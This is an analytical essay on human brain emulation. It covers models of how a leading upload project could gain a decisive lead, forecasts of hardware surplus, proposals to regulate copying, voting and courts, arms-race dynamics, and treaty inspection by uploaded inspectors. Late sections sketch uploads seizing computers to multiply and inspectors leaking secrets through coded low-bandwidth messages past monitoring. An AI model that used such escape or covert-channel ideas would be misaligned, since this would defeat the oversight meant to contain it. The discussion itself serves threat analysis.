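Shulman described the leader's progress with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that people and uploads have spent on improving emulation. The hardware, h, is the amount of computing power the project has, which stays fixed in the short run. The efficiency, e(s), is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

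ds/dt = h × e(s).

As knowledge grows, each upload needs less hardware, so the same hardware supports more researchers, who add knowledge faster. Shulman did not specify how efficiency, e, depends on the stock of knowledge, s. A simple choice is e(s) = cs<sup>r</sup>, where c is a constant and r measures how strongly efficiency responds to knowledge. Each time the stock of knowledge doubles, efficiency rises by 41 per cent if r is 0.5, doubles if r is 1, and increases by a factor of 2.8 if r is 1.5.

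If s<sub>0</sub> is the knowledge the project starts with, the solutions are:

- **r below 1:** s<sup>1−r</sup> = s<sub>0</sub><sup>1−r</sup> + (1 − r)cht. Knowledge keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- **r equal to 1:** s = s<sub>0</sub> exp(cht). Every doubling takes the same time.
- **r above 1:** s<sup>1−r</sup> = s<sub>0</sub><sup>1−r</sup> − (r − 1)cht. Each doubling is quicker than the last, and s becomes infinite when the right-hand side reaches zero.

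Suppose 2,000 people have worked on emulation for five years, so s<sub>0</sub> is 10,000 researcher-years, and the project can at first run 1,000 emulated researchers. The table shows how long it would take to make emulations ten times cheaper to run, and then ten times cheaper again.

| r | First tenfold gain | Second tenfold gain | First gain with ten times the hardware | Second gain with ten times the hardware |
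|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 180 years | 1,800 years | 18 years | 180 years |
| 1 | 23 years | 23 years | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.5 | 11 years | 5 years | 13 months | 6 months |

Ten times the hardware makes everything in the model happen ten times as fast, whatever r is, because h and t appear in the solutions only as a product. Shulman wrote that such an increase could turn steady growth into an "immediate explosion". In this version of his model, it can turn slow growth into fast growth, but whether growth speeds up or slows down depends only on r. When r is 1.5, the equation gives infinite knowledge after 20 years, or after two years with ten times the hardware, though physical limits would stop growth well before then.

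The value of r also determines what happens to a lead. Suppose the leader and a rival each start with 10,000 emulated researchers and 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge, but the rival starts a year later and learns nothing from the leader.

| r | Leader's efficiency compared with the rival's when the rival starts | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
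| 1.5 | 8 times | 27 times |

If r is below 1, the rival gradually catches up even without leaks, which is close to what Hanson expected. If r is above 1, a one-year lead could become decisive within months. But a rival with ten times the leader's hardware would catch up in about six weeks, whatever r is. A small firm that produced the first emulation might therefore soon fall behind a government that produced one a year later.

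### What the evidence can say about r

To measure r, researchers would need to know how much work had gone into emulation and how much cheaper that work had made uploads. Nobody has run a human upload, so no one, including Shulman, could measure r.

In 2013 Yudkowsky asked a similar question about AI that improves itself. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear reaction, in which the outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces. World economic growth has been roughly exponential for decades, which suggests steady returns. Human ancestors became much more intelligent without needing ever longer periods of evolution, which Yudkowsky took as a sign of higher returns. Neither example involves software that imitates a brain, so they don't narrow down r for emulation.

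Hanson expected a project to cut running costs by several orders of magnitude quite easily, after which further savings would quickly become hard to find. In the model, this implies that r would start high and then fall, so the leader would grow rapidly but only briefly.

Engineers may already know some of the easy ways to reduce the computation an emulation needs. The 20,000-chip estimate in the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* already assumes that idle synapses are skipped. A project would probably start skipping them before it ran its first upload, so its emulated researchers would have to find other savings.

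The model also counts every researcher-year equally, however it is spent. A million copies working for an hour would do 114 years of work by that measure, but they could not run one experiment, learn from it and design the next. Suppose each change to the software needs a test in which an upload lives for a year to show that it stays sane. At five times human speed, a test takes 73 days, so the project can make only five rounds of changes a year. If each round cuts costs by 20 per cent, costs fall about threefold in a year. More hardware would let the project test more ideas in each round, but would not shorten the rounds.

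### Why the last input matters

Shulman's argument holds only if a lot of hardware is available when emulation first works. That depends on which of emulation's three inputs arrives last: computing power, brain scanning or models of neurons.

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, researchers will already know how to emulate a brain by then. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom expect researchers to emulate larger and larger animals as computers improve, which would give everyone time to prepare. In Miller's scenario for the first human upload, a group with $300 million to spend rents about $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand off-peak hours, and the upload thinks at a tenth of human speed. It is no use as a worker, but it proves that cheap uploads are coming. Miller expected governments to spend trillions on the technology in the years before cheap uploads arrived,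 so the first project would have little chance of staying far ahead.

If neuron models are the last required technology to arrive, there may be a large hardware surplus, meaning more computing power is already in place than one upload needs. A small project with ordinary computers could then go quickly from emulating simple animals to running many people. A comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* explains why emulation could cause an unusually abrupt jump. Most technologies improve gradually because people have to design each step, but emulators would be copying a finished design. The commenter compares them to people learning to pick the lock on a store of advanced nanotechnology. They might improve their picks gradually, but they would get nothing from the store until they opened the lock.

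Scanning could be the last required technology to be ready, either because microscopes miss some important detail or because they work too slowly. In the first case, a better microscope might suddenly make uploads possible. In the second, a rich government could buy more microscopes and largely choose when the first upload arrived.

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to estimate which of three inputs would be ready last: computing power, scanning or neuroscience. He simulated 100,000 possible futures, choosing at random for each one how much detail an emulation needs, how fast computers improve, when large-scale research begins, how long scanning and neuroscience then take, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. The first upload arrived when all three inputs were ready.

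Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of these futures, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. Among futures in which emulation ever worked, half had uploads by 2064. In a fifth of all futures, computers never became powerful enough.

Sandberg also calculated how many uploads $1 million would run when emulation first worked. If computing power was the last requirement to be met, the money would run at most one upload, and perhaps only a thousandth of one. If scanning or neuroscience came last, the most typical results were below 1,000, but a long tail reached into the billions. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take these extreme results.

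The results depend heavily on what the program assumes about computers. With an older set of price data, neuroscience came last in 51 per cent of simulated futures and computing power in 32 per cent. Hanson complained in *Computing cost floor soon* that an early version made computing costs level off by about 2040. Sandberg then tried a version in which costs kept falling at a steady rate. This delayed the median arrival to 2115 and usually put computing power last, because the steady rate was slower than recent progress. Sandberg described the inputs as largely his own guesses.

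The program leaves out two things that could make a surplus smaller. It ignores memory, which Sandberg expected to be plentiful long before processing power. According to the 2026 memo, however, memory limits the number of uploads. The program also leaves the cost of electricity out of the arrival dates. In a separate calculation, most first uploads used far more power than a living brain, and some needed more than the whole world generates. Spare chips would be little use without the power to run them. There may also be inputs that nobody has thought to include. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argues that most forecasts of emulation consider only some of the technologies it needs and could miss the slowest one.

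### Missing data and expensive uploads

Data from brain tissue is now the main obstacle, judging by the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. A hardware surplus could build up while that data is being collected, but the memo's running costs suggest that there is hardly any surplus yet. If the data were complete today, $1 million would rent enough chips to run one upload for 25 hours.

Whether a surplus develops depends on how long the data takes to obtain. The table again assumes that the cost of running an upload halves every 2.2 years. It also assumes that world spending on chips stays constant and that uploads run at five times human speed on 1 per cent of the world's AI chips. The last column uses the growth equation with r = 1 and the same 10,000 researcher-years of starting knowledge.

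| When emulation first works | Cost of an hour of thought | Uploads running | Time to make uploads ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of 2026 | $8,000 | 20 | 230 years |
| 11 years later | $250 | 640 | 7 years |
| 22 years later | $8 | 20,000 | 12 weeks |

In the first two rows, an upload still costs more than the memo's $200-an-hour worker, so the leader would do better to hire people, and Shulman's argument would not yet apply. The argument applies in full in the last row, which is close to Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. A government that gave the project 10 per cent of the chips would cut 12 weeks to little more than one, if the uploads could test their changes that fast. The surplus could also develop sooner. The memo relies on a forecast that the world's stock of AI chips will grow two and a half times in 2027 alone.

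If AI helps to collect the data and finish the research within a few years, the first uploads will probably be few and expensive. If people have to do most of this work themselves, uploads will take decades and could then become numerous very suddenly.

But in either case, human-level AI might already exist. In Shulman's argument, the leader pulls away because only it can copy skilled engineers. Once human-level AI is widely available, every rival can copy AI engineers, and by the memo's estimate they will be much cheaper than emulated ones. The first emulation project would then gain very little from copying its staff. Shulman's argument would still apply, but to the first company or country with human-level AI.

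### Upgrading the uploads

The leader could also make its uploads more intelligent, not just cheaper to run. This could increase its lead much further, because each researcher would do better work. Yudkowsky thought cheaper uploads would soon lead to more intelligent ones. In a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he argued that anyone who could make uploads a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane would understand them well enough to upgrade them.

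Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed, so engineers could remove much of it without understanding how the mind works. The memo's figures partly support him. Programmers can cut the computing an upload needs 10- to 50-fold by skipping idle synapses, which doesn't require them to understand thought.

Larger reductions in the number of chips would be harder to make this way. If engineers cut the memo's 20,000 chips another thousandfold, an upload would have to fit on 20. Those chips could store less than a tenth of a bit for each synapse, so the engineers would have to reproduce what the synapses do together without representing each one. They might find a way to do this by understanding the brain, as Yudkowsky supposed. They might also train a smaller network to imitate the upload, and end up with a smaller copy that they understood no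 better than the original.

Uploads might be able to become more intelligent without understanding how their own minds work. They could use a form of evolution, repeating the training rounds described earlier but making small random changes to each copy's mind instead of giving each copy a different course. This would damage many copies and put the survivors' values at risk, because a test of intelligence does not measure what someone cares about. The people most willing to try it might be those least troubled by either problem.

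A careful project could leave long gaps between rounds to give each improved generation time to work out how to prevent further changes to its values. It could also stop once its uploads were somewhat more intelligent than ordinary people, and have them work on making AI safe. Either plan could fail if a less careful rival kept going, which is a reason for one organisation to control the technology or for governments to regulate it strictly.

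A project with a short lead would risk losing it by testing its uploads carefully. Suppose each round of improvement makes uploads 3 per cent more capable, and the leader runs them at five times human speed. If it tests each generation for a subjective year, it can complete five rounds in a calendar year, making its uploads 16 per cent more capable. If it tests each generation for only a subjective month, it can complete 60 rounds, making them almost six times as capable, provided the gains don't run out. But if each month-long test has a 2 per cent chance of missing a serious change in values, the chance of missing at least one during the year is 70 per cent.

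## Could laws, treaties and social ties keep a race between uploads stable?

A project could test its uploads for longer without falling behind if its rivals had to do the same. People often accept such limits, through law within a country and treaties between countries, and the hopeful argument is that uploads would accept them too because their motives would be human. In Bradley and Saad's story of Emma, some people find emulation similarly reassuring because humanity has mostly managed, without catastrophe, to bring up human brains with human values. But the people with those brains all lived at the same speed and could not copy themselves.

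Peace could break down in three ways. Uploads and biological humans could turn on each other. Copy clans within a country could clash over votes, debts and crimes. And states could fight over who controls the technology, even if each were at peace internally.

### Why groups that live together rarely fight

In 1994 Hanson asked what would happen if short people revolted tonight and killed all the tall people. Many groups could take over a society by force if their members acted together, but few ever try. Short people know that if they did this, somebody might kill all the blond people next week, with no clear end to the killing. They also have close friends who are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, ethnic groups ruled by other ethnic groups, and slaves and their owners.

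Hanson therefore advised letting uploads live and work among biological humans, and letting the two groups lend and sell to each other through the same institutions. He warned against banishing uploads to space or the oceans to avoid shocking people, against treating them as property, and against taxing them especially heavily.

The first uploads would have social ties that could help keep the peace, since they would remember their families and colleagues. Later copies would have fewer. When Ana the accountant copies herself, her husband stays with the original, and a copy that exists for an hour has no time to make friends. Speed would weaken the ties further, because a very fast upload could wait what feels like hours for a biological friend to finish a sentence. Friendship can help keep the peace only if many uploads live long lives at close to human speed.

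Uploads' fear of being robbed next could protect biological humans for longer, because uploads would differ in clan, trade, wealth and speed, and any of these differences could be used to pick the next victims. But the difference between a living brain and a program is unusually clear, so uploads might agree to rob only biological humans and trust one another to stop there.

### When a group's work is no longer worth its upkeep

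Shulman doubted that self-interest would protect biological humans. In the comments on *Emulations Go Foom*, he argued that a powerful group often refrains from abusing a weaker one because it can trade with the weaker group or tax it. Those reasons disappear once people's labour is worth less than it costs to keep them alive and others could put their land and energy to more valuable use, though reasons of conscience would remain. He expected most groups with that much power to disarm other people first, and to kill only to stop them from developing the same technology.

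Biological humans might still own a great deal, but wealth can make its owners a target. Shulman wrote that most genocides of the previous hundred years had involved robbing and murdering a minority that was richer than average. Hanson expected interest rates to rise as uploads sped up, which would give slower people a strong reason to save. Biological humans could therefore end up as a small, rich minority that does no work.

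The history does not show how likely an attack would be, because Shulman did not also count the prosperous minorities that nobody attacked. Hanson asked whether his critics really could not imagine great inequality without the poor killing the rich. He argued that the poor usually don't because everyone relies on the same property laws.

That explanation works best if uploads own property. In the accounting example, each of Ana's copies earns $10,000 a year and spends $8,000 on running costs, so most copies would have little to lose if property law collapsed.

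Uploads could also impoverish biological humans without violence. Suppose a country has 10 million biological humans, who each receive $100,000 a year from investments, and a billion uploads, who each earn $10,000. If the uploads voted to share all income equally, everyone would get about $10,900, a gain of 9 per cent for each upload and a loss of 89 per cent for each biological human. Shulman pointed out that ordinary egalitarian redistribution could leave biological humans unable to feed themselves, and that almost none of them would have the skills to earn a living as uploads.

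### Taxing copies

Voters might try to prevent this by banning uploads or forbidding them to copy themselves. Hanson thought a ban in one country would only delay the change until another country allowed it. Computers would improve in the meantime, so uploads would be cheaper and faster when they arrived, and the change would be more sudden. Even a world government might fail to stop secret copying. He recommended that politicians instead tax uploads and copies and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out.

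In the accounting example, 270,000 accountants work for $10,000 each without such a tax. If the government charged $12,500 a year for every copy, Ana's copies would need $22,500 to take home the same pay, and customers would employ 80,000 of them at that price. The tax would raise $1 billion a year, more than the $900 million a year that biological accountants earned before uploads arrived. But customers would pay over twice as much per accountant, and 190,000 copies would never exist.

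A tax larger than the worker's pay also seems to be the kind of especially heavy tax that Hanson warned against. He noted that, if each copy is counted separately, the tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich. It would be easier to defend if the biological humans who received the money had nothing else to live on.

### The democratic alternative

James Hughes, a bioethicist, wanted much more regulation than this. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". A journal published their 2006 email debate about it as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). Hanson answered that starting from a lightly regulated world did not mean he opposed regulation.

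Hughes proposed a guaranteed basic income, limits on working hours, a ban on drugs or implants that make workers loyal, and a cap on copying. Hughes also wanted governments to slow the economy if it began doubling every couple of weeks. One proposed law would require uploads to spend at least 30 per cent of their computing time on themselves. An employer who paid for all of an upload's computing time would then get only 70 per cent of it as work, so each hour of work would cost 43 per cent more.

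Hughes and Hanson disagreed about whether a cap on copying would wrong anyone. Hughes thought that only people who already exist have rights. Hanson thought it was good to create someone whose life would be worth living, so a policy that prevented vast numbers of uploads from existing had a serious drawback, though perhaps not a decisive one.

Hanson also asked whom Hughes wanted to help. One of Ana's copies, on $10,000 a year, is poor by income, but her clan is rich because its members earn $2.7 billion between them. A biological human on $15,000 a year has more than the copy, but may be closer to starvation because a living body costs more to keep. Hughes replied, "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you". That gives lawmakers little help, because who counts as poor depends on whether the law looks at copies, clans or needs.

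Enforcement is the harder problem. In Hanson's hypothetical, an upload costs $1 a year to run and the law sets a minimum wage of $100 a year. John Smith, an upload, wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers, who would cost $1 million a year to hire legally. Running 10,000 secret copies of himself would cost $10,000 a year, plus the cost of hiding the computers. An underpaid worker today can report an employer, but John's copies would not complain because they want the business to succeed.

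To catch John, inspectors would have to check every computer that could run an upload efficiently, or work out how many workers it must have taken to make each product. They would also have to stop other countries from becoming "free wage zones". Hanson concluded that this would require global governance, and Hughes agreed. The temptation to cheat grows with the gap between the legal wage and the market wage, so Hanson doubted that any government could raise uploads' pay to more than ten times its unregulated level.

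Hughes expected better technology to make enforcement cheaper. Hughes admitted to speeding to work every day and getting only two tickets in ten years, whereas cars that reported their own speed would expose every speeding driver. The public could then decide whether it really wanted the law. Voters could likewise decide how much surveillance of computers to accept to keep copying under control.

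The more hardware an upload needs, the more easily the police could find it. At the 2026 memo's estimate of 20,000 chips, one hidden upload would draw about 14 megawatts, so the electricity company would notice. If an upload ran on one chip, John could hide his whole workforce in an ordinary data centre. Copy limits would therefore be easiest to enforce while uploads were too expensive to be worth copying.

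In a comment on the debate, Giulio Prisco doubted that society would split into biological humans and uploads. He expected people to move between physical and virtual bodies, copy themselves and merge with others. That would give many people a stake on both sides, but it needs technology far more advanced than a scan that destroys the brain.

### Votes for copies

Even a country without any biological humans would need new election rules. If every copy has a vote, a clan can win by copying itself. In a city with 100,000 other voters, where an upload costs $8,000 a year to run, a clan could rent enough computers to run 100,001 extra copies on election day for about $2.2 million, then delete the copies.

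The city could require copies to exist for a year before they can vote. Buying the election would then cost $800 million, and the copies would have a year to develop their own opinions. A rich clan might still think it worthwhile, especially if the copies could work to cover their own costs while they waited.

Giving each clan one vote would remove the incentive to make copies to gain votes. But a million people who had lived separately for decades would share one vote, and those who disagreed with their clan would have no voice. Hanson thought copies would diverge quickly enough that policy should mostly treat them as separate people. He expected members of very large clans to try hard to differ from one another. Clans could also cheat by making small changes to some copies and registering them as new people.

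Hughes suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other representing bodies. A clan with a million members would be powerful in the chamber of bodies but not in the chamber of personalities. If only a few thousand people had been scanned, biological humans would control the chamber of personalities and could block any law. That would protect them from the vote to share all income, but it would also let them block every reform that uploads wanted, which uploads might not tolerate for long.

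People accept losing elections partly because they might win the next one. If one clan had a permanent majority, its opponents would have no such hope. A constitution could protect some of their rights, but someone would have to enforce it against the clan that supplied most of the voters, and perhaps most of the police.

### Debts, crimes and inheritance

A contract has to specify which copies it binds. Uploads could settle much of this by agreeing to terms before they copy themselves, as *Shulman On Superorgs* proposes. Loans are harder, because a copy who plans to end next week has little reason to repay one. Hanson suggested that lenders might lend to a whole clan of copies, or refuse to lend to any upload if one of its copies had deliberately defaulted.

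If lenders refused to lend to any clan with a member who had defaulted, they would punish clans for being large. If each of Ana's 270,000 copies had a one in 100,000 chance of deliberately defaulting in a given year, there would be a 93 per cent chance that at least one of them did. Nearly every big clan would soon be unable to borrow. Insurance would work better. If each default cost a lender $20,000, covering the losses would cost Ana's clan about $54,000 a year, or 20 cents per member.

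Criminal law could use the same method. Hanson thought courts could hold all copies responsible for what any one of them did, though he wasn't sure this was the best rule. If the punishment was a fine, clans could insure against it. Joint liability would give the other copies a reason to watch for trouble, which would help with a criminal who expected to be deleted anyway and didn't fear prison.

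But insurance cannot undo a murder, and a clan with no savings cannot pay a fine. A pirate could also commit crimes with a stolen copy and leave the clan to pay. Courts might distinguish between copies by when they split from the offender. A copy made before anyone thought of the crime is like an innocent twin, while one made after the plan was complete shares the offender's intention, even if it never had the chance to act. Judges would need reliable records of when each copy was made, which the clan would have a reason to falsify.

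Inheritance depends on death, which backups make hard to define. If an accident destroys Ana's hardware and someone restarts her from last month's saved state, she will expect to keep her house. But if two people each restart her, both new Anas will remember owning it. A rule that the original keeps everything would not help, because the accident destroyed the original. A public register could settle who owns the house by naming one saved state as the legal successor. But the owner might never die, so a country that relied on inheritance to break up large fortunes would have to tax wealth directly.

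Clans would also quarrel with the people who rent them hardware. Replying to Shulman about the Alices, the programmers whom Google evicts, Hanson suggested that owners might have to guarantee obsolete workers a retirement, perhaps a very long one in a slow virtual world. Slowing an upload saves little memory, so the owner would have to store most retired uploads and run each only occasionally. Hanson added that societies with few revolts despite offering no such guarantees would have a substantial competitive advantage. Retirement would therefore be secure only if rival societies had to offer it too.

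Ordinary human motives would support some of these rules. Clans would want a reputation for paying debts, and most people would want protection from thieves. But none of the rules works unless officials can tell who is a copy of whom and when they split, and clans would often profit from hiding both.

### Courts and elections at different speeds

Suppose an upload clan discovers that a rival is running 1,000 stolen copies of its best engineer at 100 times human speed. The clan asks a biological judge to have the machines switched off, and the judge takes a week to decide. In that week, each copy lives through 700 days, and together they do about 1,900 years of forced labour. The thief may already have sold the results by then.

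The country could appoint uploads as judges and run them at the same speed as the uploads in the case. A hearing that took five subjective days would be over in 72 minutes of ordinary time. Uploads would get quick justice, but biological humans could not follow the hearing. The table shows how hard it is for one law to count time for both groups.

| Rule | What an upload at 100 times human speed experiences if the law uses calendar time | What biological humans see if the law uses that upload's subjective time |
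|---|---|---|
| 30 days to appeal | 8 years | 7 hours |
| A four-year term of office | 400 years | 15 days |
| A ten-year prison sentence | 1,000 years | 5 weeks |

If uploads ran much faster than biological humans, it would be hard to set legal timescales that suited both. An appeal deadline set for uploads could pass while a human slept, and if elections kept to a human schedule, an upload who voted against a government could experience several lifetimes before the next vote.

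One solution is to pause the disputed machines as soon as someone complains. The stolen engineers would not suffer while they waited, because a paused upload experiences nothing. But a business paused for a week would fall almost two subjective years behind its rivals, so companies would have a strong reason to file false complaints against competitors. Courts could demand a large deposit from anyone who asked for a pause, which would protect businesses, but poor uploads could not afford it.

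Uploads could elect their own local governments as often as they liked and share a slower national government with biological humans. The national government would have to limit itself to matters that could wait. Biological humans could also appoint fast representatives, perhaps uploads of themselves, but they would then have to trust someone who had lived for centuries since they last talked.

Governments could instead set a speed limit. Uploads would have some reason of their own to obey it, since they would want to work at the same pace as their colleagues. But a clan that secretly ran faster could get ahead, and inspectors would have to find it the same way they would find John Smith's hidden workers.

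The memo's highest estimate for uploads on current hardware is five times human speed. At that speed, a week's wait for a judge would feel like five weeks to an upload, and many people already wait longer than that for a court. Existing institutions might cope with such uploads if judges gave urgent cases priority.

### Why computer security could decide the outcome

All these laws assume that owners control their computers. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights over computing time. If computing time were easy to steal, emulation would be more likely to destabilise relations between states.

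Theft would matter so much because a stolen computer could run another copy of the thief. Suppose an upload needs 100 subjective days to break into a machine that can run one more copy of itself. At 100 times human speed, that takes one calendar day. If every copy does the same, their number doubles daily, and after 20 days there are more than a million of them. At five times human speed, the same growth would take 400 days. This example is invented and assumes that the defenders never fix the weakness the thieves are using, although the defenders could employ uploads too. But an army that grew this way would need no factories or territory, so a small group might threaten a state.

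One of the paper's scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science-fiction forum. The thread's original poster added that a capable AI could probably hack or enslave an upload fairly easily. If so, uploads that arrived after human-level AI would need even better security than the ones in the paper.

Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since more people could then be among the first uploads. This agrees with Hanson's argument against delay. Neither argument covers whether research on emulation would speed up more dangerous kinds of AI.

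Eckersley and Sandberg expect open research to make emulation safer if the computers that run uploads can be kept secure. One benefit is that a project that publishes its methods cannot get far ahead. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may make things worse, because anyone who stole computers would have software to run on them. They point to some arguments that security is achievable, and tentatively recommend open science and free software.

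Open software would make other rules harder to enforce, though. John Smith could download the software he needed to run his hidden workers, so a government that wanted to cap copying would have to control the hardware instead. That would be easiest if uploads needed rare and expensive chips.

Uploads would want to protect the machines they lived on, but the security of their software would depend on engineering and on whether attack is easier than defence.

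### Whether states would fight over uploads

Shulman predicted that governments would take over any private emulation project. He thought they were less likely to let firms develop the technology freely than to let private citizens own nuclear missiles.

James Miller described the danger as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides would both do better by cooperating but each gains by refusing to. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer to slow down and make sure that uploads were safe, but each would be better off racing, whatever the other did.

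Hanson replied that emulation lowers the cost of labour, so countries and firms would adopt it as they would any cheaper technology. Uploads can do any kind of work, whereas nuclear weapons are useful only for war. He accused Shulman of assuming that everyone would expect a total war and therefore fight one.

In *Total Tech Wars*, a post from 29 November 2008, Hanson warned that careless talk about a war over uploads could help start one. He argued that a total war exists whenever any substantial group believes it does, because the others then have to defend themselves. Governments have also wasted a great deal of money on technology races they believed they had to win. He would rather see firms pursue profits and come to depend on one another, as they do when they expect peace.

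Hanson conceded that a group could gain enormous wealth if it made the final breakthrough in modelling the brain when computers were already cheap. If that group also believed it was in a total war, it might turn its wealth into an overwhelming military advantage.

In the comments on that post, Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technology. With the first, nobody can dominate the world even if everyone keeps secrets. With the second, one side pulls ahead if competitors keep secrets, but not if they share. With the third and most dangerous kind, somebody could take over even if everyone shared. Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecy applies only to the second kind, where people's expectations decide whether they share. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was probably of the second kind and AI of the third.

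Emulation could be any of the three, depending on how large a lead the first project gained. If the first uploads were slow and expensive, talk of total war would be mistaken and harmful. If a large hardware surplus had built up, a government would have good reason to worry about its rivals even if they had never threatened it. Hanson's warning would still be useful then, because panic would make an agreement harder to reach, but staying calm would not reduce the lead.

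Miller also argued that war is rare today mostly because it isn't profitable. Among the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon, more than a third of men die in warfare. They share the same human nature as people in peaceful societies, so human nature alone cannot explain why those societies are peaceful. Whether uploads with human motives fought would probably also depend on what they stood to gain.

Shulman thought an arms race with so large a prize could end safely if either states signed treaties backed by inspection, which he preferred, or everyone else trusted the motives of whoever was winning.

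### How good inspections would have to be

A simple calculation shows how much a treaty would demand of its inspectors. Let H be what a country gains by honouring the treaty, G what it gains by cheating without being caught, and p the chance that inspectors catch it. If a country that is caught gains nothing, cheating is worth G(1 − p) on average. Honouring the treaty is better when

p > 1 − H/G.

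| Gain from successful cheating, compared with honouring the treaty | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 2 times as large | 50% |
| 10 times as large | 90% |
| 100 times as large | 99% |

The last row matches Yudkowsky's figures for a hostile AI with a decisive lead, which would gain 10 units of value from trade and 1,000 from taking over. A human government might care less about ruling the world, or have scruples about how it took power. But Shulman wouldn't be surprised if North Korea's most powerful people kept the future's resources for themselves, instead of sharing them with everyone, if that made each of them a million times better off. If the penalty for cheating were heavy, a lower chance of detection would be enough to deter it, provided other countries were still strong enough to impose the penalty.

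States may accept inspection out of fear, even without goodwill. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that countries in a standoff over dangerous AI projects would have reason to become more transparent and let others verify what they are doing, because that would reduce the risk of sabotage or a pre-emptive attack. The same would be true of a standoff over uploads.

The usual objection to inspectors is that they might be spies. Shulman suggested a solution that would only work with uploads, in which each government would supply copies of someone it trusted. The copies would work in joint teams inside the countries they were monitoring. They would run in a program that protected them from tampering and whose code everyone could read. All of them would see the same camera and sensor feeds. Each member could separately alert the world to a violation, so no government could silence a team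 by corrupting only some of its members.

The inspectors could send out only short, public messages, which would make it hard to hide coded information in them. The program would also regularly restore each inspector from a saved state, erasing whatever it had learned. A country could therefore show the inspectors its military secrets without worrying that they would reveal them.

The limit on inspectors' messages would have to be very strict. A stolen upload would fill petabytes, so an inspector could never smuggle one out, but an encryption key may be only 256 bits long. A secret code that passed ten bits a day could reveal the key in less than a month. If inspectors could report only "violation" or "no violation", any attempt to send a code would set off alarms.

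Restoring the inspectors to an earlier state would make them less effective, because they would forget what they had learned about the sites. They could leave notes inside the sealed program for the copies that replaced them, as long as nobody outside could read the notes. A violator might still avoid detection by spreading its activities over several sites, or over a longer period than any inspector could remember.

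The host country would also own the buildings, the power supply and probably the cameras. It could show the team false pictures or tamper with the chips. The governments would need hardware that all of them had checked and that nobody could secretly alter afterwards. They would also have to let inspectors observe a great deal, because Shulman's teams would test everyone in the world for violations. A team able to do that could also help a world government put down any opposition.

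The plan could rely partly on human motives. Plenty of people are loyal to their country, and many might accept losing a week's memories to prevent a war, though fewer would agree to lose a year's. Governments could test candidates and choose those who didn't mind, so the plan would need only a few suitable people who were willing.

The greatest difficulty would come at the beginning, when only one country had uploads. Its rivals would have no uploads of their own to send as inspectors, and they could not trust inspectors supplied by the country they wanted to inspect. The leader could offer to scan people its rivals chose, but the rivals would need to check that the scans were faithful, and the leader would have to reveal much of its technology to allow this. The leader would also have the most to gain from refusing at this stage.
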